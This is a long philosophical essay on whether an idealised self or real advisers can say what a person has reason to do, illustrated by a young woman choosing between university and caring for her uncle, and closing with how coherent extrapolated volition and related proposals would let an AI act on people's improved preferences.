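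A deeper reason why the 68% doesn't carry over to the ideal self is that the studies compared relatives' predictions with what the patients said while they were well. The patients were guessing about a condition most of them had never been in, and Walsh and Ayton's students show how gloomy such guesses can be. If a wife predicts that her husband would refuse dialysis and he says so too, her prediction is scored as correct, even if he would have been fairly content on it. She has predicted what he would choose with his mistakes uncorrected, and Ines can already say what she would choose with hers uncorrected.

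If Ines's cousin has lived away from home, Ines may learn more by asking whether her cousin liked it than by asking whether Ines would. *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste* cites evidence that people are bad at predicting what their friends will enjoy, even after a long relationship, and that how much they liked the thing themselves can be a better guide.

### What friends notice

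Friends might still know what Ines is like, even if they can't say what she would choose. The psychologist Simine Vazire tested this in a 2010 study of 165 people, who rated their own personalities and were each rated by four friends. Vazire compared the ratings with how the people performed on behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits. Their friends were better judges of traits connected with intellect, and neither was better at judging traits such as talkativeness. Vazire argues that this is because anxiety is hard to see from outside, while most of us would like to be clever, which makes it hard to judge ourselves fairly.

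If that is right, Ines should trust her own judgement of how much she worries, but listen to her friends about whether she is good at mathematics. They may also have seen her drop an evening class as soon as someone else in it was better than her, though she remembers dropping it because her uncle had a cold. She can't easily tell love of her family from fear of being a beginner, so a friend who remembers that the cold lasted only three days could help her work out why she quit.

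But her friends have only seen her at home, with somebody depending on her. If they say she is not the restless type, they may be describing the life she has led rather than her character. Some of the people who know her also stand to gain from what they tell her. Her brothers could sincerely say that she was born to look after people, but they would also avoid paying for a carer if she acted on it.

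### Who is similar enough?

Ines can learn about herself from a witness's report only if the two are alike in the respects that matter. *Word-of-mouth and the forecasting of consumption enjoyment* (He and Bond, 2013) studied this with jellybeans. People predicted how much they would enjoy a flavour from a reviewer's numerical rating, a written comment, or both. Those who had only the rating mostly copied it. When the reviewer shared their tastes, this worked well, with an average error of about 13 points. When the reviewer's tastes were different and nobody had warned them, the error was about 40. A warning reduced it to 25. But wrongly warning people about a reviewer who did share their tastes raised their error to about 33.

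When people had the reviewer's written comment, telling them how similar the reviewer was to them made no reliable difference. He and Bond think that readers worked out the similarity from the reviewer's reasons. They give the example of a glowing review of a block of flats that is mostly about the swimming pool. A reader who doesn't swim can rate the flats lower, which she couldn't have known to do from the five stars alone.

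So Ines should ask people why they are glad they left, not only whether they are. If a woman says she is glad because her father used to hit her, Ines can set that report aside. If another says she discovered she could think about a single problem all afternoon, that gives Ines something to look into. The method has a limit, though. A reader knows whether she swims, but Ines has never had a free afternoon, so she doesn't know whether she could spend one thinking about a single problem.

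Ines also cannot easily tell from past agreement whose judgement to follow. In a study of jokes, Analytis and colleagues found that people with little experience did best to average the opinions of a large group. Picking out people with similar tastes helped only after someone had rated about 15 jokes, because with fewer ratings it was too hard to tell who was similar. Most people leave home once, so they cannot build up a similar record of agreement about leaving. Ines could compare notes with her witnesses about films and food, but agreement on those is poor evidence that two people will feel the same about leaving an uncle.

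A small group can be enough for matters of taste. According to IESE Business School's summary of a study on this, the best number of opinions is 10 to 15, provided the people are similar to the person asking but different from each other. Ines could reasonably hope to find ten such people.

### Ten people who left home

Suppose Ines finds ten such people, and nine are glad they left while one is sorry. Earlier we supposed that staying is worth 50 to her, that leaving for good is worth 90 if it suits her and 10 if it doesn't, and that a trial term is worth 85 if leaving suits her and 45 if it doesn't. If she takes nine in ten as her chance that it would suit her, leaving for good is worth 82 on average and the trial 81, so she should leave for good without a trial.

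But she found her ten through the university. Suppose 100 people from families like hers have gone there, and 60 are glad they went and 40 are sorry. Of the 60, 45 are still around or still answer the university's emails. Most of the 40 went home and would rather not discuss it, and only 5 can be found. Ines could therefore meet 45 people who are glad and 5 who are sorry, a ratio of nine to one. Nobody has lied to her, and her ten may be an excellent sample of the people she could have met.

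If she drew ten names at random from all 100 people, she would hear from nine or more glad people less than one time in twenty, but drawing only from those she can reach, she will hear from that many about three times in four.

She could correct for this if she knew how much easier it is to find the glad ones. If a glad person is *k* times as likely as a sorry one to be among her witnesses, and nine in ten witnesses are glad, then the share of glad people among everyone who left is 9/(9 + *k*).

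| *k* | Share who are really glad | Leaving for good | Trial term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82 | 81 |
| 3 | 75% | 70 | 75 |
| 6 | 60% | 58 | 69 |
| 9 | 50% | 50 | 65 |

In the story *k* is 6, since she can reach three-quarters of the people who are glad and one-eighth of those who are sorry. The trial is then clearly better than leaving for good. If *k* were 9, leaving for good would be worth no more than staying at home. Ines doesn't know *k*, and interviewing a hundred people from the same source wouldn't help, because the sample would be just as lopsided. If she had met her ten through her aunt, who knows everyone who ever came back, the sample would have been skewed the other way.

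It would help to choose the witnesses before she knows how any of them turned out, for instance by tracing everyone from her school who left in a particular year. She could also ask each witness what became of the others who started at the same time. A former roommate may know that someone went home at Christmas and didn't come back, even if that person would never answer an email from the university.

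Sorting the witnesses by similarity quickly shrinks the sample. Suppose seven of the ten left a brother or sister in charge at home, and the one who is sorry is among the three who didn't. If Ines's brothers won't help, those three seem the most relevant, but two out of three without regrets is very little to go on. She might equally sort the witnesses by whether they enjoyed studying at school, or by how ill their relatives were, and each way would give her a different figure.

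### Glad because it changed them

Even with a complete list, there would still be the problem that people who left may be glad they did because leaving taught them to value what it gave them. On the scores we used before, where *w* is the weight someone gives to closeness to her family and the rest goes to learning, staying is worth 2 + 6*w* and leaving, with a visit home each month, is worth 9 − 5*w*. Suppose a woman began, like Ines, with *w* at 70%, and her years away lowered it to 50%. By her present weights, leaving scores 6.5 and staying 5.0, so she says truthfully that she made the right choice. By her original weights, staying would have scored higher, at 6.2 to 5.5.

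Her sister turned down the same offer, and her *w* has risen to 90% after years of looking after their parents. She scores staying at 7.4 and leaving at 4.5, and she is just as glad and truthful as her sister. If Ines interviews both, she learns that she will probably approve of whichever choice she makes, which is reassuring but doesn't help her choose.

The sisters can still be useful witnesses. The one who left may not know whether she found out something about learning or only got tired of missing people, but Ines can ask her about things that don't depend on her present weights, such as how often she really went home and what she did on Sunday evenings in her first year. "Once a month turned out to be enough" and "I stopped minding" can sound like the same answer, but the first suggests that Ines has scored a monthly visit too low for closeness, while the second may mean only that the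 woman came to care less.

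## Does reasoning with others help decide what counts as a reason?

When Ines asks a former student about the first winter away, she is collecting evidence, and her ideal self could have got it another way. But some philosophers think that talking a decision through with someone is itself part of deliberating well, or even that a reason just is the kind of thing one person could properly offer another in such a conversation. If they are right, an ideal self who works everything out alone may be the wrong one to consult.

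### Manne's argument

Kate Manne defended the bolder claim in 2014. She starts from P. F. Strawson's contrast between two stances we can take towards a person. Usually we engage with her, which includes arguing with her, thanking her and resenting what she does. If she is very drunk, we may stop engaging and think about how to get her home. In Manne's version, quoted in Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, to engage with someone is to treat her as a "sovereign creature" who is equipped and entitled to decide for herself. The alternative is to treat her as an object "to be managed, cured, or navigated around".

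1. Reasoning with someone about what she ought to do is a way of engaging with her.
2. A reason for A to φ is a consideration that A's ideal adviser would be apt to cite in favour of φ-ing, while reasoning with A in an ideal way.
3. Suppose an adviser tries to get A to do something, knowing that no amount of talking and reasoning would give A any motive to do it. The adviser has stopped engaging with A and started trying to manage her.
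4. A's ideal adviser knows what could move A, so she will not cite considerations in favour of such an act.
5. So A has a reason to φ *only if* A would end up at least somewhat motivated to φ after her ideal adviser had reasoned with her.

Manne's adviser is a flesh-and-blood human being rather than A+. The adviser knows the relevant facts, reasons as well as a human being can, wishes A well, and is the person best suited to "getting through" to her. Like Williams's condition, the conclusion can rule out reasons but cannot establish that someone has one.

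Manne's view rules out some reasons that most of us believe in. Williams described a man who is nasty to his wife and has nothing in his motivational set from which sound deliberation could lead him to be nicer. If his ideal adviser could not persuade him either, Manne accepts that he has no reason to change. She thinks this is sad but probably true, and that we can still call him callous.

Manne (2011) had already defended a similar view in *Not by Reasons Alone*, without relying on conversation. On her account, objective values supply reasons, but a person's lack of desire can veto them. In her example, a poor painter called Vincent writes to an advice columnist to ask whether he should go back to a respectable job. He says he does not care about comfort, money or fame. If he means it, the discomfort of his life gives him no reason to stop painting, even though comfort is good and would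 give most people a reason to stop.

Ines has not vetoed university in this way. Vincent knows what discomfort is like and doesn't mind it, but Ines does not yet know whether she would care about a life of study. An adviser might find out by talking to her, and could describe a free morning in ways she would never have thought of. So under Manne's condition, Ines can have reasons that she could not reach by thinking alone.

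But Manne's condition can also take reasons away. Brunero points out that it is in one way stricter than Williams's. A person might be able to reason soundly from her motives to an act, yet not accept the reason for it even in an ideal conversation. Suppose Ines could reason soundly from her curiosity to going to university, but she stops listening whenever anyone raises the subject, however tactfully. Williams could say that she has a reason to go but refuses to hear it. Manne would have to say that she has no reason, which gives her stubbornness too much weight.

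### Is there a point in saying it?

An obvious objection is that a claim can be true even if there is no point in making it. The wife's needs may give the nasty husband a reason to be nicer even if he will never listen. We can easily explain the adviser's silence without supposing that the husband lacks this reason. Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, thought that speakers should make their contributions relevant to the purpose of the conversation. A remark that is certain to achieve nothing may be irrelevant, and it may also be rude.

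Manne proposes to start with what people do when they talk and reason together, and to explain reasons by their role in that practice. On her approach, it makes no sense for a reason to apply to someone if there would never be any point in offering it to her. Brunero admits that an objection begs the question if it assumes the opposite, and therefore looks for objections that do not.

Someone may be so taken in by propaganda that not even an ideal adviser could get her to accept the evidence. She surely still has a reason to believe what the evidence supports. Otherwise it is hard to say what is wrong with her condition, which seems bad largely because it makes her insensitive to such reasons. If she can have reasons for belief that she cannot be brought to recognise, perhaps she can have such reasons for action too.

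This puts some pressure on Manne, but she could answer that belief and action differ. Evidence bears on what is true, whatever the believer wants, and the dispute is about whether anything similar holds for action. Brunero uses such a difference elsewhere in the same paper, against Julia Markovits's argument that reasons for action depend on our desires much as reasons for belief depend on what we already believe. Brunero replies that a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug is not to blame if she knows nothing of the patient's rare allergy, but is to blame if she knows and does not care. So neither side can simply assume the analogy between belief and action.

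Brunero's other objection works better, because it accepts Manne's method. People reason *about* each other as well as *with* each other. Two friends might list the pros and cons of a third friend, Bernie, going to the University of California in Los Angeles. The items on the list behave like reasons, since they can outweigh or undercut one another and together support a verdict about what he should do. Yet the friends can include an item even if Bernie would never be moved by it. Brunero compares Manne's procedure to watching only a baseball league in which the pitcher has to bat, and concluding that nobody can pitch without a place in the batting order.

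Manne could say that the friends are listing what would be good about Bernie's going, not his reasons for going. Her thesis distinguishes evaluating someone from prescribing to him, and connects reasons with prescribing. But the friends are asking what Bernie should do, and if he walked in halfway through, they could continue the same list. Unless we already accept Manne's theory, we have no obvious ground for saying that some items stopped being reasons when he arrived.

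### When the conversation changes her

Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, objects that the ideal conversation can destroy the motive it is supposed to test. Hyun's example is Ms. Introvert, who gets lonely if she speaks to nobody for too long, but whom any conversation exhausts for weeks. She has been alone for a long time, and an old friend is in town, so she plainly has a reason to ring the friend. But after talking to an ideal adviser, she would have had enough company and would not want to ring anybody.

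This is the conditional fallacy again, the flaw because of which the example model leaves out the angry squash player's reason to keep away. Manne anticipated the problem and suggested distinguishing conversations more finely. The man with the glass of petrol has a reason to find out what is in it, although he would lose interest once his adviser had told him. We can consider a shorter conversation, in which the adviser only asks whether he would like to know and he says yes. Hyun accepts this for the man with the petrol, but even the shortest exchange leaves Ms. Introvert tired.

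Hyun's other character, Mrs. Prideful, loses every ordinary desire, including the desire to eat, when she meets someone far more rational than she is. A defender might reply that the adviser best suited to her would hide her superior rationality. Mrs. Prideful would then keep her appetite, but an adviser who has to hide so much about herself seems to be managing Mrs. Prideful rather than engaging with her.

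Brunero thinks that Nate, who loves surprise parties but hates spoiled ones, is a problem for Manne too. Brunero compares him with another guest of honour, who also loves surprises but would not mind if this one were spoiled. Both walk into the living room and have a wonderful time. If a reason has to survive a frank conversation about it, the party gave only the second guest a reason to walk in. Yet the guests differ just in how they would have reacted to a spoiled surprise, and neither surprise was spoiled.

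These cases are odd, and a more careful formula might deal with them. But Hyun also offers a different explanation of the link that makes Manne's view attractive. Manne doubts that reasons could be largely independent of the activity of reasoning with people. Hyun agrees, and proposes that reasoning with someone about what she ought to do just is helping her recognise some consideration as a reason. This explains the link without defining reasons by ideal reasoning, just as we can explain how mountaineering is linked to mountains without defining a mountain as whatever an ideal mountaineer would climb.

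That leaves Manne's bold claim without much support. But it doesn't weaken the more modest claim that good deliberation often needs other people, because a reason can exist independently of our conversations and still be very hard to find alone.

### An adviser who does not hand down a verdict

The adviser in the advice model does little of what advisers usually do. She forms a wish about what Ines should do, and that wish determines what Ines has reason to do, but Ines never asks her anything.

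In *Thinking Together*, Habgood-Coote (2024) argues that ordinary advising is a joint activity called "collaborative deliberation". Two people think together about a problem that belongs to the person being advised. They treat it as shared, but this is a kind of pretence. The problem remains hers, the reasons that bear on it do not change, and she still has to decide.

Each part of this account excludes some cases. Runners planning their Sunday route together are not advising each other, because they will make one decision together. When Zahir comes home and complains about a colleague, he is annoyed that Marta suggests solutions, because he only wanted to vent; they had no shared aim of solving anything. Hannah is giving advice when she draws up a marathon plan for Tariq. When she starts ringing him at dawn, delivering his meals and booking his physiotherapy, she is acting as though they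 had made the plan together, and he could fairly tell her to stop.

An adviser need not recommend anything. Habgood-Coote gives an example close to Ines's situation. Fred is thinking of leaving his home town, where his partner is determined to stay, and wonders whether they should separate. His friend Alex asks what his partner thinks about the move and whether he has considered the various ways of living apart. She offers no opinion or information. Habgood-Coote still counts this as advising, because Alex's questions are part of the thinking that leads to Fred's decision. If she had instead cheered him up with a game of tennis, she might have helped him think well, but she would deserve no share of the credit for his thinking.

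Habgood-Coote distinguishes people who need advice by what they lack. Someone out of her depth needs a trustworthy recommendation, and someone who lacks facts needs information. Someone with a lot at stake may have the facts and the skill but want another person to go through the decision with her, and a novice wants to get better at deciding. A bare verdict from an ideal self would serve only the person out of her depth. Ines is partly in all four positions, and if she takes the verdict on trust, she will be no better at making the next decision, which will come soon after she arrives.

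Joint deliberation also lets Ines question the advice she is given. If a parent orders a teenager to be home by half past ten, he can only ask her to change her mind. If she advises him not to drink more than two beers, he can ask what would be so bad about a third, and if he wins the argument, she ought to withdraw the advice. Similarly, if a friend says that Ines should go because she will love the work, Ines can ask how the friend knows, and whether loving it would make up for seeing her uncle once a month. By the end she may have a recommendation whose grounds she understands, which she could not get from an ideal self that told her its choice without its reasons.

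The beer example also shows why this account does not support Manne's bolder claim. The parent's advice can be challenged because whether it is right depends on reasons that existed before she spoke. Habgood-Coote says that an adviser goes wrong if she changes the problem by creating new reasons. He allows an exception for ties, where advice may just break the deadlock. If Ines's ideal selves do disagree, a friend who says "just go" might help by breaking the tie, but the friend would not be reporting what Ines had reason to do.

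### Asking instead of imagining

Jürgen Habermas has a stronger argument against solitary reflection, but it concerns moral rules. Kant told each of us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow, and he suggested that a person could run this test in her own head. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) thinks Kant could suggest this only because he assumed that each of us can imagine being in everyone else's situation. Nobody can do that when people live very different lives. Habermas replaces the private test with a public one, in which a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a practical discussion. Each person's yes or no is "nonsubstitutable", meaning nobody else can give it for her.

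Habermas also holds that people's agreement about facts is at best evidence of the truth, whereas their agreement about a norm, if reached under the right conditions, helps to make that norm valid.

This does not carry over directly to Ines's choice. Habermas separates questions about what is fair to everyone from questions about who a person is and how she wants to live, which he assigns to discourses of self-clarification. His view therefore doesn't require Ines to have her brothers' agreement before she studies engineering. But her decision also raises a question of fairness, because her family has an unstated rule that the daughters look after the old. Ines can't establish whether the rule is fair by imagining what her brothers and uncle would say about it, nor can they by imagining what she would say.

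The discussion Habermas describes is also idealised, since a norm needs only the agreement that people *could* give if they argued without coercion. A real family argument is then evidence of what an ideal one would produce, so we face the same difficulty as with the ideal self, but have more people to imagine. Gaon, in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, objects that Habermas has to presuppose an abstract and "unencumbered" participant. If Gaon is right, Habermas remains closer to Kant's solitary reasoner than he hoped.

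In *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (1997), Iris Marion Young opposed the advice to put yourself in another person's place, whoever the person and whatever the topic. La Caze (2020) explains in *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other* that, for Young, people's life histories and social positions differ so much that we cannot understand another person's experience by imagining ourselves having it. An able-bodied person who imagines using a wheelchair, for instance, may mostly be imagining her own dread of it. To understand someone else's experience, she has to ask, and be ready for an answer she did not expect.

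Ines has thought a lot about her uncle's Sundays without asking him about them. She assumes he dreads them. He may enjoy having the house to himself, or he may be lonelier on weekdays, or it may upset him that she would turn down a university place for his sake. Any of these would change what her ideal self, who presumably knows the truth, wants her to do. Young's point also affects how Ines should think about that ideal self, whom she cannot ask and whose history differs from her own more than her uncle's does.

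Young's *Social Difference as a Political Resource* makes the corresponding case for democratic discussion. People in different social positions know different things about their society. By sharing what they know, they can correct the bias that arises when one group's partial view defines the problem, as the brothers' view mostly has in Ines's family.

### Would an ideal self not know all this already?

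A defender of the ideal-self test can reply that Ines has to ask her uncle because she doesn't know what he would say. On this view, conversation helps only by giving people knowledge they lack, so her ideal self, who knows everything, including what he would say, doesn't need it.

The reply is correct for anything settled before the conversation. If Ines's uncle has always hated Sundays, he only passes on that fact when he tells her. The reply also covers many objections that seem to depend on the exchange. Suppose Ines tells a friend that she must stay because her uncle needs her, and a minute later says that she couldn't bear the guilt. The friend asks which of the two it is. Nobody could have raised that objection before Ines spoke, but only Ines needs it, because her ideal self never confuses the two motives. Winokur (2022) argues that people reason together better the more they know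 about their own minds, and Ines might learn more about hers from this exchange.

Other questions are not settled until somebody speaks. Suppose Ines promised her uncle that she would not move away while he was alive. Even if he would release her as soon as she asked, and her ideal self knew this, the promise would bind her until he actually released her. Similarly, a surgeon who is sure a patient would consent still has to get her consent. The advice model can handle this, though, because an ideal self who knows about the promise would want Ines to ask her uncle to release her.

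The case is harder if her uncle has never considered whether he would mind and will decide while they talk, partly in response to what she says. Habermas expects something like this when he says that participants must be willing to revise their descriptions of themselves and others. If Ines has three things she could say at each of ten turns, the conversation could go in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways even if her uncle's response to each is fixed. He may give his blessing in some and beg her to stay in others. A fully informed self could know how every conversation would go and still not know which outcome should count. She could consider only the conversations that Ines conducts well, but several thousand of these may remain, and they may end differently. The quick reply assumes that other people already have their answers, but they often don't on the most important matters.

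### What groups are good at

People may well reason better together on some problems, such as a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In a common version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Most people choose the E alone, or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

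Suppose one person in ten can solve the puzzle alone. The chance that a group of five includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so that is the share of groups that would get it right if they only copied their cleverest member. If three groups in four got it right after discussion, some must have found an answer that none of their members would have found alone. For example, one member might see that the 4 proves nothing, and another might then think of the 7.

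Wason's puzzle has a correct answer, and anyone who sees it can show the others why it is correct. Someone who thinks Ines should leave cannot offer that kind of proof, and discussion may work quite differently without it. If the arguments on one side are easier to make persuasive, whatever the merits of the case, a group can end up further towards that side than most of its members were at the start.

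Advice about careers may be biased towards whichever option is easier to speak about persuasively. Among Ines's friends, it is easier to speak persuasively about seizing an opportunity than about spending an ordinary week with an elderly relative. At her aunt's table, the opposite would be true. Neither conversation need involve an identifiable mistake, and if both persuaded her, she would not know which to believe.

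### Whom should she ask?

In a lecture published in 1946, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who came to him during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to join the Free French forces in England but did not know whether to leave his mother, who lived only for him. Sartre told him that he was free and must choose. Habgood-Coote counts this reply as a case of advising without giving advice. Sartre also remarked that choosing an adviser already commits a person, since someone who goes to a priest has chosen that priest and more or less knows what the priest will say.

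Ines is in the same position. She could ask a lecturer, her aunt, or the cousin who takes over at weekends, and she can guess roughly what each would tell her. If she picks the one whose judgement she respects, she is relying on her present values, which are among the things she wanted help with. Asking could still help, because people can respect someone for being honest or hard to fool without knowing what she will say, and Ines could deliberately ask someone whose answer she can't guess. But if she has always thought of curiosity as idleness, she may not think the lecturer has good judgement at all.

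Ines's advisers may disagree. Sometimes they disagree about a fact, such as how often she could get home, and they can check the train times. Sometimes they agree on the facts and still disagree about what she should do. In the scores we used before for a life with one visit home a month, staying is worth 2 + 6*w* and leaving 9 − 5*w*, where *w* is the weight on closeness to her family. The lecturer and the aunt both accept these scores, but the lecturer puts *w* at 50%, so leaving wins by 6.5 to 5.0, and the aunt puts it at 80%, so staying wins by 6.8 to 5.0. If Ines averages their weights to get 65%, staying wins by 5.9 to 5.75. A third adviser at 60% would pull the average down to about 63%, and leaving would narrowly win. Averaging is therefore less impartial than it looks, because the result here depends on whom she invited.

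It would be more useful for Ines to listen while the lecturer and the aunt explain their weights to each other. The aunt might turn out to be thinking of a niece who left and never came back, which is a fact about someone other than Ines. Or they may understand each other perfectly and still differ. Ines would then have learned that the choice depends on how much closeness matters to her, and that no other adviser can find that out for her.

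Advisers can also manipulate the people they advise. Manne's ideal adviser is the person best able to get through to Ines, and that person would also be best able to manipulate her. Manne rules this out by making the adviser virtuous and well-disposed, but a brother may be neither. Williams once suggested that we might explain sound deliberation partly by distinguishing the kinds of help a person may get with it from manipulation. We then need to know what manipulation is. If it is influence that moves someone by something other than reasons, we cannot also use it to explain what reasons are.

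Lies and threats are easy to exclude, but it is harder to say what is wrong when an adviser says only true things. Suppose one of Ines's brothers mentions their uncle's fall last winter whenever she brings up the university, and never at any other time. The fall happened, and it matters. Habgood-Coote allows advisers to try to change a person's preferences as well as her beliefs, so the brother's wish to change her mind is not what is wrong with what he does.

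Ines could ask whether her brother's remarks would still move her if she knew exactly how and why he was making them. Her uncle's fall would still count, because he could fall again. The dread she feels each time she opens the prospectus might not count once she noticed the timing of her brother's remarks. This test catches a good deal of manipulation, but it misses influence so thorough that she would approve of it afterwards, as people do after successful indoctrination. It may also catch harmless influence. A friend who exaggerates her confidence in Ines to get her through the interview would probably fail the test, though Ines might still be grateful to her.

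Refusing to discuss the decision would not remove the influence Ines's brothers have had on her since childhood. It would only mean that nobody else had the chance to ask her about that influence. A person might still prefer to decide alone, and Fletcher (2016) notes in *Shared Autonomous Reasoning* that on many philosophical views, sharing autonomous reasoning seems incoherent because the point of autonomy is to think for oneself.

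## What does this mean for proposals to extrapolate human preferences?

Ines is free to ignore any adviser, real or ideal. But some people have proposed building an AI that would work out what our improved selves want and then act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known such proposal in 2004. He thought an AI much more capable than us should aim at humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we want to be.

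Yudkowsky's definition also requires the AI to act on our extrapolated wishes only where they agree, much as we earlier counted a comparison as settled only when every acceptable idealisation gave the same result. The AI should also extrapolate us in the way we would wish. This is open to Carlsmith's objection that we can't consult our idealised selves about how to idealise us. Finally, the wishes should be those we would have if we "had grown up farther together".

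The condition that people had grown up together makes contact with others part of the idealisation. Someone could meet the other conditions, such as learning more or thinking faster, alone.

### One person or everybody?

In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the essay that set out Sobel's objections, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson distinguish *personal* CEV, which extrapolates one person's preferences, from *global* CEV, which extrapolates humanity's. They suspect that we can't work out global CEV without at least partly working out personal CEV, which looks a lot like an ideal adviser.

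Their notes mention a variant that Nick Tarleton described in 2010. It corrects each person's factual mistakes and lets her reflect separately. The improved selves then negotiate over what the AI should do. This may give a different result from growing up together. Suppose Ines's brothers are extrapolated separately. Each learns everything about their uncle's care, but nobody challenges his assumption that daughters should look after the old, so he brings it to the negotiation. If the three had grown up farther together, Ines would have had years to ask her brothers why the rule exempts them.

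They would also have had years to wear her down. Yudkowsky's phrase does not settle who influences whom.

The phrase also makes it hard to extrapolate Ines's preferences before everyone else's. To predict what she would want after ten more years of talking to her uncle, the AI has to predict what he would say, which depends partly on what she says to him.

### A method or a definition?

Muehlhauser and Williamson think some objections to ideal advisers are weaker against CEV, because CEV has a different purpose. A philosopher who *defines* a person's good as whatever her ideal self would want needs a clear and plausible answer in every case, so one bizarre case can refute the definition. Personal CEV is a method an AI could use to find out what is good for someone, and a method can be useful even if it sometimes fails, just as a thermometer is useful even though a hot drink can spoil a reading.

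This is a fair point about odd cases such as Baker's potion. But a method can only find out something that does not depend on the method. David Enoch made a similar point with the example of a watch, which we have reason to repair only because the time does not depend on it. If CEV is only a method for finding out what is good for Ines, then her good must be something other than what her extrapolated self would want, and the essay does not specify what that is.

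A person's extrapolated selves may disagree about which of two lives is better for her. If their wishes define her good, their disagreement may mean that neither life is better and the AI has nothing left to discover. If their wishes are only evidence of her good, one life might still be better, and the AI should look for more evidence.

In the comments, Yudkowsky used a chess analogy to explain why CEV takes the form it does. Telling a chess programmer that the program should make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed ones, is correct but useless advice. The programmer needs a definition that a computer can apply, such as a test for whether a position is a win. A slow computer can't search every line of play, but with that definition it can at least approximate the best move.

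Yudkowsky wanted a similarly usable account of helping someone:

1. The AI observes a person and builds a model that predicts her decisions.
2. It separates what she ultimately values from what she believes.
3. It replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones.
4. It runs the model again to see what she would choose.

If a thirsty woman mistakes a glass of bleach for water, the original model predicts that she will drink it. The corrected model predicts that she won't, so the AI brings her water.

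He admitted that a realistic model of human decisions would be very messy, and that getting coherent wishes out of it is not a trivial problem. He answered Sobel's worry about too many voices by writing that there is no such thing as too many, only the number you can model on the available hardware. That answer concerns how many of Ines's selves a computer could consult, but Sobel wanted to know which of them should count.

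### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson try to answer Sobel with an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament, where they would vote and trade with each other.

The parliament gives the AI a way to combine voices that disagree. It also doesn't need the amnesia model, because each member lives only one life and nobody has to remember thousands. Voting can produce a cycle, as we saw, but members who trade can sometimes reach a compromise that voting would miss. Suppose two of Ines's selves score three plans.

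| Plan | Engineer self | Niece self |
|---|---|---|
| Leave, and keep weekends free | 12 | 0 |
| Leave, but come home most weekends | 10 | 9 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 13 |

If they tossed a coin between their favourite plans, the engineer's expected score would be 6 and the niece's 6.5. Both would score higher by agreeing that Ines should leave and come home most weekends. Each self compares the plans only by her own scores, so nobody has to decide whether a point for the engineer is worth as much as a point for the niece.

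But they agree only because the alternative is a coin toss. If failing to reach a deal meant that Ines stayed at home, the niece would already have 13 and no reason to accept 9. If it meant that Ines left and kept her weekends free, the engineer would already have 12 and no reason to accept 10. Someone has to choose what happens if the talks fail, and that choice can decide the result.

Muehlhauser and Williamson list other gaps. Each member may misjudge the lives she hasn't lived. If most of the possible lives would drive Ines insane, choosing members at random could produce a parliament with an insane majority. It is also unclear how the parliament would address Sobel's fear that an ideal self would think the actual person better off dead. And if the simulations are detailed enough, the members might be people to whom we owe something. Yudkowsky wanted the models to be abstract enough to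 avoid creating people, but said he had no good idea how to give a model concern for conscious experiences without making it conscious.

One commenter asked why we should trust a parliament to settle conflicts within a person when nobody thinks a real parliament settles how to compare different people's well-being. The essay claims only that its authors would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted. That seems right, and they could still disagree with the vote.

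### When should she look back?

Several recent proposals give up the idea that an AI should find our final wishes and carry them out. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from evidence that people's preferences change as they use technology, so an AI that serves our preferences will also shape them. They propose limits on how it may change people, rather than a ban on all influence, which would be impossible to follow.

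One limit concerns whether the person would endorse what happened when she looks back. Let τ be a whole course of events and θ_T the person's preferences at its end, time T. The rule is

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

where D measures how dissatisfied she then is with what happened, compared with changes that were readily available, and ε is the most dissatisfaction we will tolerate. Kanwal and Tran call the rule "horizon-relative", because everything is judged from T. They mention that one could instead require endorsement over a longer period, but they fix a single end point for simplicity.

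A lot depends on that choice. In the earlier scores for a life with one visit home a month, *w* is the weight Ines gives to closeness to her family. Suppose she leaves, grows less attached to home, and becomes more attached again when her uncle is dying.

| When she looks back | *w* | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 70% | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| After one year | 65% | 5.9 | 5.75 |
| After three years | 55% | 5.3 | 6.25 |
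| After ten years | 75% | 6.5 | 5.25 |

An AI that had encouraged her to leave would pass the test after three years and fail it after ten, unless ε were large. Only the weights by which Ines judges the life have changed between these dates. Whoever chooses T therefore decides which set of weights the test uses.

An AI could also pass by making her easy to please. Kanwal and Tran try to prevent this with other limits. For example, the AI must not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and it may move her preferences only so far and so fast from where they would have gone under some baseline. If Ines's *w* would have fallen to 67% under the baseline but falls to 60% with the AI's help, the limit applies to the seven-point difference.

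The baseline can include some help. For a student, it might be the influence of a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's preferences are already developing in a harmful way. For example, the deferential wife will continue to defer without intervention, so a friend who taught her to notice her own opinions would use up the influence budget, while her husband would use none of it.

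Kanwal and Tran also discuss a much more cautious rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which allows an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. The rule is safe, but an AI following it would probably do nothing most of the time. It could not encourage Ines to leave, since leaving is worse than staying by some of her possible weights. Kanwal and Tran conclude that because preferences change, we can't say what an AI should aim at without deciding which changes count as improvements. We met the same problem with the two sisters, one of whom left her husband while the other learned to obey hers.

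### Doing without an end point

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, treat CEV as a forerunner of their own proposal to build AI that actively helps people flourish. But they do not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent end point. They expect many people and communities to pursue different goods, with help from systems that they choose and can change. For instance, someone might authorise an AI to hold her to her long-term goals, much as a client relies on a lawyer's judgement but keeps the final decision.

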